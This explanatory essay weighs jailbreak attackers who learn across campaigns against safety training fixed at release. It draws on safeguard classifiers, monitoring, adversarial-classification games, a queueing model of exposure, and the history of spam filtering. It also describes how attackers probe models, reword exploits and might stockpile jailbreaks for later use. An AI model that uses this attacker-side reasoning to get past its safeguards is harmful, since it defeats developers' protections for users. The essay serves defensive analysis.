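# Attackers who learn across campaigns, and whether safety training done once can keep up

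## Learning attackers and fixed defences: the background

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent. Developers defend chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by training them, before release, to refuse harmful requests. That training then stays the same until the next version comes out, while attackers can change their methods at any time. Some take general ideas that have worked before and try them on the next model, or on the same model after developers repair it. Whether training done once can hold up against such attackers depends on how quickly they adapt and how quickly developers respond.

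### How developers make a model refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. This includes safety fine-tuning, which is further training before release to refuse harmful requests. Human raters may score sample answers so that training can push the model towards the kind they prefer, or the developer may write rules and train the model to follow them. Both methods change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that also determine the rest of its behaviour.

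This makes refusals awkward to update, because there is no separate list of forbidden things for an engineer to edit. Safety learned this way belongs to one model and one training snapshot (*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, 2026), so developers have to redo the work when the model changes. Retraining a leading model is also slow and expensive. According to Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, the safety training of deployed models is often "months or more" behind the latest jailbreaks. Safety training also carries over only imperfectly to requests unlike the ones in training. A new release can still bring a large improvement. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

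Developers add safeguard classifiers around the main model. These are separate models, usually smaller, that screen what users send and what the main model produces, and block whatever looks harmful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company makes them. Staff write down which uses are prohibited, borderline or plainly fine, generate artificial conversations of each kind, and train the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with the first generation of them in place.

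Offline monitors review conversations after the model has answered. They can't stop the answer, but they have more time and computing power for each conversation, so they can catch things that the real-time classifiers miss. Staff can then warn users or close their accounts, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. The company also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and Anthropic's investigators use what they find to improve the classifiers. Stacking safeguards like this is usually called defence in depth. Its purpose, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), is "to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures".

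Developers can change some layers much faster than others. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), making a new classifier takes 30–40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one to two hours, though it sometimes takes days to reach users. The company expects that it can often adjust its classifiers to a new attack in 1–10 days, but estimates weeks to months if the attack exposes a more basic weakness and calls for a new kind of defence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a careful redesign that took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the rules for one classifier and retrained it for a model already in public use. Some changes need no training, such as editing the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. OpenAI also has an internal classifier that applies a written policy, which lets the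 company change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

Developers could in principle keep updating the main model between releases. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer who adds each newly found jailbreak to the training data of both the assistant and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. That example is hypothetical, though, and the quick repairs that Anthropic describes are to classifiers. So it is fair to treat safety fine-tuning as a static defence, meaning one that does not change between releases, whatever attacks it meets. Classifiers backed by monitoring can form an updating defence, which developers change during deployment in response to attacks they observe, but they too are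 static if nobody retrains them.

### What attackers keep

Piet and colleagues divide a malicious prompt into an exploit (the wording that gets past the safeguards) and a payload (the harmful request). An exploit that works with a wide range of payloads is a universal jailbreak. The easiest way to attack a model is to copy someone else's exploit and send it repeatedly. A fixed set of known jailbreaks is a reasonable test of a model's defences against attackers who do this, and OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra.

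An adaptive attacker changes the attack during a campaign, which is a set of attempts that share a goal, a target and a period. Each refusal gives the attacker a clue about the limits of what the model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test for this, in which automated attackers probe the model and adjust to its answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's allotted attempts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the imbalance that results when the attacker learns from every exchange while the defence stays the same.

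A learning attacker carries strategies and lessons from one campaign into the next, while an adaptive attacker may forget everything when a campaign ends. A strategy is the general idea behind an attack, apart from its specific wording and target.

Suppose a fraudster goes door to door collecting for repairs to a village hall roof that doesn't need them. If he gives the same speech at every house, the neighbours soon warn each other about a man in a green coat collecting for the roof, and people stop giving. If he watches each person's reactions and adjusts the speech, he does better for an afternoon. But suppose he also writes in a notebook: *people give more readily when they believe the neighbours have already given*. He can still use that lesson the next week in another town, wearing a different coat and collecting for a lifeboat. Warnings about particular speeches don't protect residents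 from him, because he can use the lesson to write new ones.

The residents could focus on the note instead of the speech, for example by refusing to give anything at the door. That would work against the lifeboat appeal as well as the roof appeal, but it would also turn away every honest collector. Defenders of AI models face the same trade-off.

Published work on jailbreaks gives some support to the distinction between wording and strategy. According to *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, attack programs tuned against one model often produce prompts so tailored to it that they fail on others, which suggests that wording may not transfer well between models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) expected attackers to modify an existing jailbreak until it got past an updated defence, so they tested their defences on unseen variants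 of each strategy as well as on the form they had trained against. They proposed that developers watch for new attacks and block them quickly, whereas earlier work had mostly tried to build one system that resists every attack.

It is hard to know how many attackers record what they learn from one campaign to the next, and many surely don't. But a single attacker who learns can supply methods to many others who only repeat them. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic was most worried about someone who finds a ready-made universal jailbreak on the internet and uses it without needing to understand why it works.

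### The measures

Suppose that 10,000 inputs reach a safeguard classifier in a day, and that 100 of them are attacks. The counts below are made up.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the defence misses (5 out of 100, or 5%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Because harmless inputs are so much more common than attacks, even a 1% false positive rate means that more than half of the 194 blocked inputs were harmless. Developers therefore push the rate far lower. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, which in the table would mean about five wrongly blocked inputs instead of 99.

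Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A classifier that blocks everything has no false negatives, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate that came with it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 with a "safety margin", blocking many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

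The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which an attack works. It can differ from the false negative rate. If the model itself refuses two of the five attacks that the classifier missed, three succeed, and the attack success rate is 3%.

An attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per harmful goal. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at one goal, each with an independent 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The same defence therefore has an attack success rate of 3% per attempt and 78% per goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often mix up quantities like these, and that the comparisons also depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful enough to count. The calculation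 above also assumes independent attempts, but real attempts aren't independent, especially when the attacker learns from each one.

The choice of test attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its fixed set from prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models, and notes that those models' low scores are to be expected.

All these figures describe a defence on one day. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives that makes the classifier less accurate. In the setting Piet and colleagues study, the right label for each prompt stays the same, but the mix of prompts changes as attackers invent new exploits and ordinary users find new things to ask. This drift gradually raises the 5 in the table's top row, and can also raise the 99, even though nobody has changed the classifier. Jailbreak detectors do decay in this way within months.

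### Three quantities to compare

Whether defenders keep up depends on how often attackers find new strategies, how long each strategy keeps working, and how long defenders take to respond.

Response time runs from the first use of an attack to a working defence against it. It includes the time before defenders notice the attack, which may well be the longest part and is certainly the hardest to measure. If an attack circulates privately for two months before anyone notices, training a classifier in half an hour does little to shorten the total. Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer one month from spotting a rising risk to bringing it down, and say that the figure is an arbitrary placeholder.

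The working life of a strategy differs from the response time. A strategy can keep working after the response if the fix stops only one wording, as the warning about the roof did. It can also stop working without any response, if a new model happens to be immune. One convenient summary of working life is the half-life of an attack, the time after which it has a one in two chance of still working.

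A forecast in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report ties the three together. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for the covered models to be available on one day in every 5–10, or less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a new strategy appears every 50 days and each works for five days, the model is open to attack one day in ten. If attackers start to find strategies twice as often, it is open one day in five, unless defenders halve the time each strategy works. If each strategy works until the next release, six months away, new ones appear long before old ones stop working, and the model is open nearly all the time. A model that relies on safety fine-tuning alone is roughly in this last position.

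The harm from a hole that stays open for a day depends on what the attacker wants. Anthropic's forecast concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a hole that closes after a day would do limited damage. It admits some uncertainty, since a person might get a usable plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help, in which case even a fast response may come too late.

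No single kind of evidence measures all three quantities well:

- Formal models, which describe the contest mathematically, can show which quantity decides the outcome under given assumptions, but they can't supply its real value.
- The records of spam and malware defence show how working lives and response times develop over many rounds, in systems that resemble chat models only in part.
- Laboratory experiments can measure how many new attacks one round of training stops and how much retraining adds, against attackers that the researchers chose or built themselves.
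- Dated posts from jailbreak communities come closest to a direct count of new strategies and how long they last, although they leave out whatever attackers kept private.
- Tests and repairs of deployed models give actual response times, for the handful of cases that developers have chosen to publish.

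## What formal models of the arms race predict

Mathematical models of this contest are about two decades older than today's chat models. They began with spam, whose senders study the filters and rewrite their messages to get past them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that the usual methods for coping with concept drift don't fit this case, because they account for changes in the mail over time but not for changes made in response to the filter.

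### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues set up a game with two players. The defender trains a classifier to label each message as spam or innocent. The defender's payoff rises with every correct label and falls with every wrong one. Examining a feature of a message may also lower that payoff, though in spam filtering the reduction is close to zero. The attacker's payoff rises when a spam message gets through and falls with every change made to it. The attacker can't alter anyone else's mail.

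The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in innocent mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The more the defender minds losing innocent mail, the higher they set the threshold.

The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message is 6 points over, and that each innocent-looking word the attacker adds takes off 2 points and costs 1 unit. Three words are enough and cost 3 units, so the attacker adds them if delivery is worth 20 units. If delivery is worth only 2, the attacker leaves the message unchanged and the filter catches it. When words differ in both cost and effect, finding the lowest-cost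 set is computationally hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast approximate method.

The defender's reply is to run this reasoning backwards. For each incoming message x′, the new filter works out which original spam messages the attacker would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the attacker would change into x′

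A message that falls just under the threshold because of three conspicuously innocent words now looks suspicious, while one that looks like undisguised spam becomes less suspicious than before, since a competent spammer would have disguised it.

To test this, Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. In one scenario the simulated attacker could add up to 20 words to a message. In another, the attacker could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. These are the errors when wrongly blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message:

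| Filter and attack | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| New filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words cut the share of spam that the ordinary filter caught from four-fifths to zero. A new filter designed to counter the attacks recovered everything the defender had lost to added words and most of what it had lost to synonyms. It also remained effective when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail rose to a thousand times the penalty for missing spam, although it then missed 164 messages with added words and 229 with synonyms.

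Dalvi and colleagues put the defender in about as good a position as possible. They assume that each player knows the other's costs, and that the attacker knows every parameter of the filter but believes the defender hasn't noticed anything. They also assume that the defender knows exactly which kinds of change the attacker can make. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge. But they also gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter by probing it, so dropping that assumption doesn't help the defender much. The assumption about the defender's knowledge is harder to justify for chat models, because nobody has a list of all the ways to reword a harmful request, whereas a spam researcher can list the possible changes to an email, such as adding a word or swapping a synonym.

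Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with the attacker studying the latest filter each time and the defender adapting again. The new kind of filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the two sides never settled into a stable state. The new filter's results alternated between two values because of the words the attacker added. Once spam is full of some innocent word, the retrained filter stops counting that word as a sign of honest mail, and the attacker drops it. In the next round the word appears only in honest mail, so the filter counts it as a good sign again and the attacker can use it again.

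The filter in that experiment retrained only on the latest round. A defender who also kept the old spam might have broken the cycle, but Dalvi and colleagues didn't try this. An attacker who learns would do well against any defender who forgets earlier attacks.

### When the defender has to commit first

In the single round the table describes, the defender moves last. A developer who releases a chat model with fixed safety training moves first, and attackers can then study the model for months before the developer moves again. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied this kind of game to spam filters.

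They contrast it with two older approaches. A defender can prepare for the worst, as if the attacker wanted only to cause filtering errors. This is too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants money, which isn't the exact opposite of what the email provider wants. Or the defender can look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. That is safe only if there is a single equilibrium, the attacker plays it too, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter when choosing. The last condition fails if the attacker can send test messages, as anyone with an account can do with a chat model.

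The Stackelberg defender assumes instead that the attacker sees the filter's settings and then alters the mail to minimise the combined loss from getting blocked and from making changes. The defender works out this response for each possible choice of settings, and picks the settings that leave the defender best off. If several responses suit the attacker equally well, the defender plans for the most damaging one.

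Nested problems like this are very hard to solve in general, so Brückner and Scheffer focus on a manageable class of them. In this class, the attacker's best response is to push each message directly against the filter's weights, which lowers the message's score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. A filter that relies heavily on a few telling words is therefore easier to fool, and a defender who has to commit to a filter does better to avoid such reliance.

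Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four archives of dated email, training each filter on 400 messages from the oldest part of an archive and running it on the later mail in date order. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method that ignores the attacker, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, the counts were 16 and 14. Expecting some response from the attacker therefore helped a good deal, but getting the order of moves right added very little. The Stackelberg filter's advantage nearly disappeared in an archive that covered only three months, and it shrank as the filters got more training mail.

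The spammers in the archives were responding to other filters, or to nothing in particular, and had never encountered these ones. The results are decent evidence that a fixed filter stays effective longer if its designer expects spam to change, but they don't show how it would perform against someone who had studied it.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the idea to jailbreaks. An automated attacker searches through possible moves against a language model, while a defending agent tries to anticipate the search and block it. Successful jailbreaks went from dense clusters to isolated points. The paper interprets this as a sign of a local equilibrium, in which the attacker has almost nothing to gain by deviating. But a local result covers only the region the attacker searched, and an attacker who learns may use a strategy from outside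 it.

The same limit applies to any Stackelberg solution. The solution is the best single commitment against the responses the defender has thought of, but it may still work poorly.

### How fast is fast enough?

None of these games models elapsed time, so they can't show how quickly a defender has to respond. A simple calculation from queueing theory gives a rough idea, though its rates are invented for illustration.

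Suppose attackers find new strategies at random moments, λ of them a month on average, and each strategy works for L months on average before something stops it. This is like a shop with unlimited staff, where customers walk in at random, nobody queues, and each leaves when finished. The number of customers in the shop at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with mean λL, and the chance that the shop is empty is e^(−λL). The chance that at least one strategy works at a given moment is therefore

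1 − e^(−λL)

If an attacker finds one new strategy a month on average and each works for six months, the chance that the attacker has a working strategy at any given time is 99.8%. This is roughly the case for a model that nobody repairs between releases. If each strategy works for 18 days, the chance is 45%. US export controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted that long in June 2026, while Anthropic trained a classifier against a reported jailbreak. If each strategy works for one day, the chance is 3%.

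The chance of being exposed on a given day depends only on the product λL, and halving a strategy's working life helps much more when that life is already short. At one find a month, cutting it from six months to three lowers the chance from 99.8% to 95%, while cutting it from 18 days to nine lowers it from 45% to 26%. The gains become substantial once defenders block strategies faster than attackers find new ones. At the same rate of discovery, Anthropic's forecast of one exposed day in every 5–10 would require a working life of about three to seven days.

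A new release that stopped every known strategy would help only briefly. If attackers find an average of one new working strategy a month and none are fixed, the chance that at least one works climbs back to 63% after one month and 95% after three.

A strategy's typical working life can also mislead. According to course notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, the Poisson result holds however the service times vary, so only their mean matters. Service times here are how long each strategy works. If a developer stops nine strategies out of ten within a day and the tenth survives for 171 days, the mean is 18 days and at least one strategy works 45% of the time. If the tenth were also stopped within a day, the figure would be 3%. A developer who reports only the typical repair time leaves out the mean, which matters more.

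Learning attackers raise λ, because each strategy they find gives them others to try. Suppose every new strategy leads to four reworkings that also get through, so that the defender faces five finds a month instead of one. How bad this is depends on how much each repair covers:

| | Each works for six months | 18 days | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reworkings | 99.8% | 45% | 3% |
| Four reworkings, each needing its own repair | over 99.9% | 95% | 15% |
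| Four reworkings, three of them stopped in advance by the first repair | over 99.9% | 70% | 6% |
| Four reworkings, all stopped by one repair | 99.8% | 45% | 3% |

To get back from 95% to 45% by speed alone, the defender would have to cut the working life from 18 days to under four. A repair that covers the whole family of related attacks achieves the same reduction without being any faster.

These figures are somewhat too high for the middle rows. Reworkings tend to follow soon after the original, so their working lives overlap more than those of strategies found at random times, which leaves more days when no strategy works. More seriously, the formula omits the cost of false positives. Dalvi and colleagues included that cost in their game, and their defender let more spam through as the penalty for blocking legitimate mail rose.

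The assumption most likely to fail is that λ is constant. Attackers might run out of ideas, or better AI tools might help them find strategies faster. Attackers might also find strategies and not use them.

### Attackers who hold jailbreaks back

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, looks at that last possibility. An attacker with a good jailbreak has to decide whether to use it now or save it. Using it risks having it discovered and fixed. Models also keep getting more capable, so a jailbreak that still works next year will unlock more than it does today.

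Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits, h the half-life of the jailbreak while it stays unused, and τ the time in which AI capability doubles. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds one more unit of value, so that a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is then

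U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The attacker should wait as long as the growth in value outweighs the growing risk of losing the jailbreak. The risk takes away a fraction (ln 2)/h of the expected value each month. The growth adds a fraction 1/(τ + Δ), which shrinks as the wait gets longer. The two are equal when

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

and if that comes out negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. With the essay's τ of 4.3 months, the results are:

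| Half-life of the unused jailbreak | Best delay | Chance that it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 0 | nearly 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

Attackers gain nothing by waiting if unused jailbreaks have a half-life of less than about three months. With a half-life of six months, waiting gains them about 20% but carries a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, so a cautious attacker, or one who needs money this month, would probably not wait. With a half-life of twelve months, the case for waiting is strong. If jailbreaks lasted as long as undisclosed flaws in ordinary software (a median of about five years, according to the essay), the best delay would be nearly seven years, which is far too long to rely on the trend.

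The value of τ matters less than the half-life. τ comes from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert needs, an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161 days), or about every 89 days if the count starts in 2024. With the 89-day figure, the best delays become 1.4, 5.7 and 14.4 months. Only the shortest half-life changes from no wait to a short one.

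The assumption about value is much less certain. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* says it could be wrong in either direction. If value doubles with each doubling of capability, instead of going up by a fixed amount, no intermediate delay is best. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life longer than τ should wait for as long as the trend lasts, and everyone else should act immediately. The smooth curve also averages over attackers who want very different things. If an attacker wants one particular thing, such as a working phishing kit, and today's models can already provide it, waiting gains nothing, whatever the half-life. If the thing is just out of reach, the attacker should wait only until a model can provide it.

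Task length is also a questionable measure of criminal usefulness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real economic work, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Later in the year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Capability is clearly still growing fast, but the doubling time of 4.3 months is a rough estimate of the rate.

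*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups plan like this, stockpiling jailbreaks as others stockpile software exploits. It gives no direct evidence, though successful hoarding would leave little to find. It also suggests that many skilled people haven't yet tried to jailbreak models, because the models are still too weak for their purposes. That would affect defenders in much the same way as stockpiling, since λ would rise as models improve and past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones.

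The formula assumes an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. A learning attacker may do better by using one wording now and keeping the strategy for later. If the developer's repair stops only that wording, the attacker loses very little and has no reason to wait. Hoarding makes most sense against a defender who is good at blocking whole families of attacks, because using one wording would then give away the whole strategy.

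The essay also assumes that defenders strengthen their safeguards when they discover new attacks, though it acknowledges that some don't and that very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance, and credited the improvements to engineering effort, so a half-life measured on one company's models may not hold for another's. Some developers evidently make that effort, since 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and at least 11 against Fable 5. Hoarding jailbreaks is pointless against a developer who never repairs anything, because attackers can keep using the same one.

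Responding quickly to observed attacks does little about hoarded jailbreaks, because the defender hasn't seen them. Their half-life depends on whether someone else finds and reports the same jailbreak, whether it fails on the next model, and whether a repair made for another attack also blocks it. In the queueing calculation, hoarded jailbreaks are like the one strategy in ten that survives for 171 days. A developer can shorten their lives by searching for jailbreaks before attackers use them and by making each repair as broad as honest users will tolerate.

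## Spam filtering: a long record of defenders who retrain

For nearly thirty years, email providers have faced attackers who learn, and researchers have recorded much of the contest. Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007. Most users saw little of the increase because providers kept changing their filters.

### From hand-written rules to daily retraining

The first filters were hand-written lists of rules. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, recalls early subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which a simple rule could catch. When filters began to search the body of the message for words like "viagra", spammers split those words with stray punctuation or web-page code invisible to the reader. Filter writers then removed these insertions before searching and treated them as further evidence of spam.

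SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, has several hundred such rules. Each rule that matches a message adds to its score, and the filter normally treats a total above five as spam. The drawback is that somebody has to notice each new trick and write a rule for it.

In the late 1990s researchers began to let filters learn from examples instead. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, an early test of this approach, cites only one previous attempt to use machine learning, from 1998. The paper tested a naive Bayes filter, like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game. Such a filter is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other. Multiplying the words' ratios, as in the example below, is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

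Suppose spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal numbers, and the filter blocks a message if the odds that it is spam are above 99 to 1. The percentages below are invented, and show what share of spam and of legitimate mail contains the word.

| Word | Spam | Legitimate mail | Ratio | Spam, after spammers adapt | Ratio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 5% | 8 | 40% | 8 |
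| pills | 20% | 1% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| meeting | 1% | 20% | 1/20 | 20% | 1 |
| attached | 5% | 40% | 1/8 | 40% | 1 |

A message with "free" and "pills" has odds of being spam of 8 × 20, or 160 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "meeting" and "attached". The odds fall to 160 × 1/20 × 1/8, or 1 to 1, and the message gets through. As more spammers do this, "meeting" and "attached" become as common in spam as in honest mail. A filter retrained on that spam gives each of them a ratio of 1, and the odds return to 160 to 1.

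Retraining too early achieves less. If "meeting" appears in only 10% of spam and "attached" in only 20%, each has a ratio of 1/2, the odds that the message is spam are 40 to 1, and it still gets through. Retraining also makes legitimate mail look more like spam. If a colleague writes "I'm free for the meeting, agenda attached", the odds that the message is spam rise from 1 to 20 before retraining to 8 to 1 after it. The filter still delivers the message, but would now block it if the colleague also mentioned pills.

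Microsoft trained its first learning filter on mail that twenty users had collected and labelled, then didn't update it for many months. That worked while few people had filters. Once filtering spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007 Microsoft's Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good mail. Engineers could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour. They had also moved to learning methods that could halve the spam that naive Bayes missed.

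Spammers adapted to this too. Before mailing in bulk, they opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some kept checking the accounts during the mailing and changed their methods when messages stopped arriving.

### Tricks that died and tricks that lasted

Updating a filter worked best against tricks that spammers could carry out in only one way. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with numeric codes, which a mail program displays as ordinary letters. Honest senders almost never do this, so filters could detect it easily, and spammers had dropped it by 2004. The older trick of breaking up words with invisible code has many variants, some of them hard to detect. Its share of Hotmail's spam grew from 7% to 15% over the same year.

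Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, looked for such patterns on a larger scale. They ran an archive of spam through 495 SpamAssassin tests, each of which detects one construction technique, and tracked how common each technique was over time. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, did the same with over 600 tests on 169,274 messages that mail systems in South Africa received between 2003 and 2007.

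| Fate of the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 39% | 18% |

About half of the techniques died out in both studies, but the agreement may be partly luck. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which count a technique as extinct even if it hardly ever appeared. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin. Neither set of counts can show whether filters drove out a technique or spammers lost interest in it.

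Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, came closer to an answer by also analyzing the filters. They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The new rules in each release matched less and less spam after the release date, except for the 2009 release, which was probably too recent to show a decline. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of that from 2007.

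As at Hotmail, some techniques became less common and others more common. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and a type of malformed message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, even though SpamAssassin checked for them.

Some of these declines would have happened anyway, because filter writers add rules for whatever is common in spam at the time, and spam fads usually fade after they peak. The sharp drop in 2007 suggests but doesn't prove that spammers were reacting to the new release.

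Many spammers didn't keep up with the filters. In 2010 the newest filter release worked best on only 60% of spam, and older releases worked better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were still using old bulk-mail software. They warn that a filter developed only against the newest spam may let the old kind back in, a weakness that Dalvi and colleagues' simulated filter had. Guerra and colleagues propose combining old filters with new ones.

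A spam-filtering rule can stay useful after it is published. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by a SpamAssassin developer, gives the example of a rule that recognises one format of the divider between the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of a large spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate mail. Spammers' software probably generated the divider, so avoiding the rule would have meant changing the software, which is harder than changing the wording of a message.

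### How quickly an unattended filter gets worse

Fawcett argued in 2003 that researchers were wrong to test filters on a fixed set of messages, because real spam changes constantly. Some topics, such as mortgage offers, are always present, others are seasonal, and some appear suddenly, as when spammers advertised playing cards of "Iraq's Most Wanted" in April 2003. Words that identify spam during such an episode are nearly useless a few months later.

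The amount of spam also varies. In one user's mail, its daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. This variation affects which filter is better, because a missed spam message is a slight irritation while a lost legitimate message may be a disaster. If a lost message counts as ten times worse, the better filter when spam is scarce can be the worse one when it is plentiful. Fawcett concluded that filters should let users state how much each error matters to them.

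Drift alone may do less damage than this suggests. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, trained a filter on one month of a person's mail and tested it on mail from up to about ten months later. They measured the chance that the filter rates a random legitimate message ("ham") as more spam-like than a random spam message. For one recipient this rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, well within the margin of error. For another it rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% after six or seven months. Even after this five- to tenfold increase, the filter still ranked nearly every pair correctly.

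Hotmail's experience was much worse. Within a week of deployment, spammers were beating some techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail. The most likely explanation is that stored mail, like the mail in Brückner and Scheffer's tests, can't react to the filter, whereas spammers had good reason to study a filter that protected hundreds of millions of inboxes. Similarly, a fixed defence for a chat model could hold up well against last year's jailbreaks and still fail soon after release.

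Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found that retraining a filter on new spam and old legitimate mail taught it to recognise new messages instead of spam. It relied on dates, server names and other signs of age, and its errors on legitimate mail rose sharply. Removing those signs from the messages largely solved the problem. A developer who trains a safeguard classifier on this week's jailbreaks and last year's harmless conversations risks a similar rise in false positives.

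### Why email providers can keep up

Email providers train their filters on messages that users report as spam. A large provider can pool reports from hundreds of millions of users, so the first people to receive a new message help protect the rest. Filter companies also set up trap addresses that should never receive legitimate mail. When a message arrives at one, the filter can look for near copies elsewhere. Spammers therefore have to get past the learning filter and also vary each copy enough to avoid a match.

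Providers also judge the sender. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued in 2006 that content filters were "fighting a losing battle", because spammers can change their text more easily than engineers can build filters. Spammers have more trouble changing how their mail travels across the internet, so in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) studied over 10 million spam messages, collected over 18 months, for traits such as which ranges of network addresses send the most spam.

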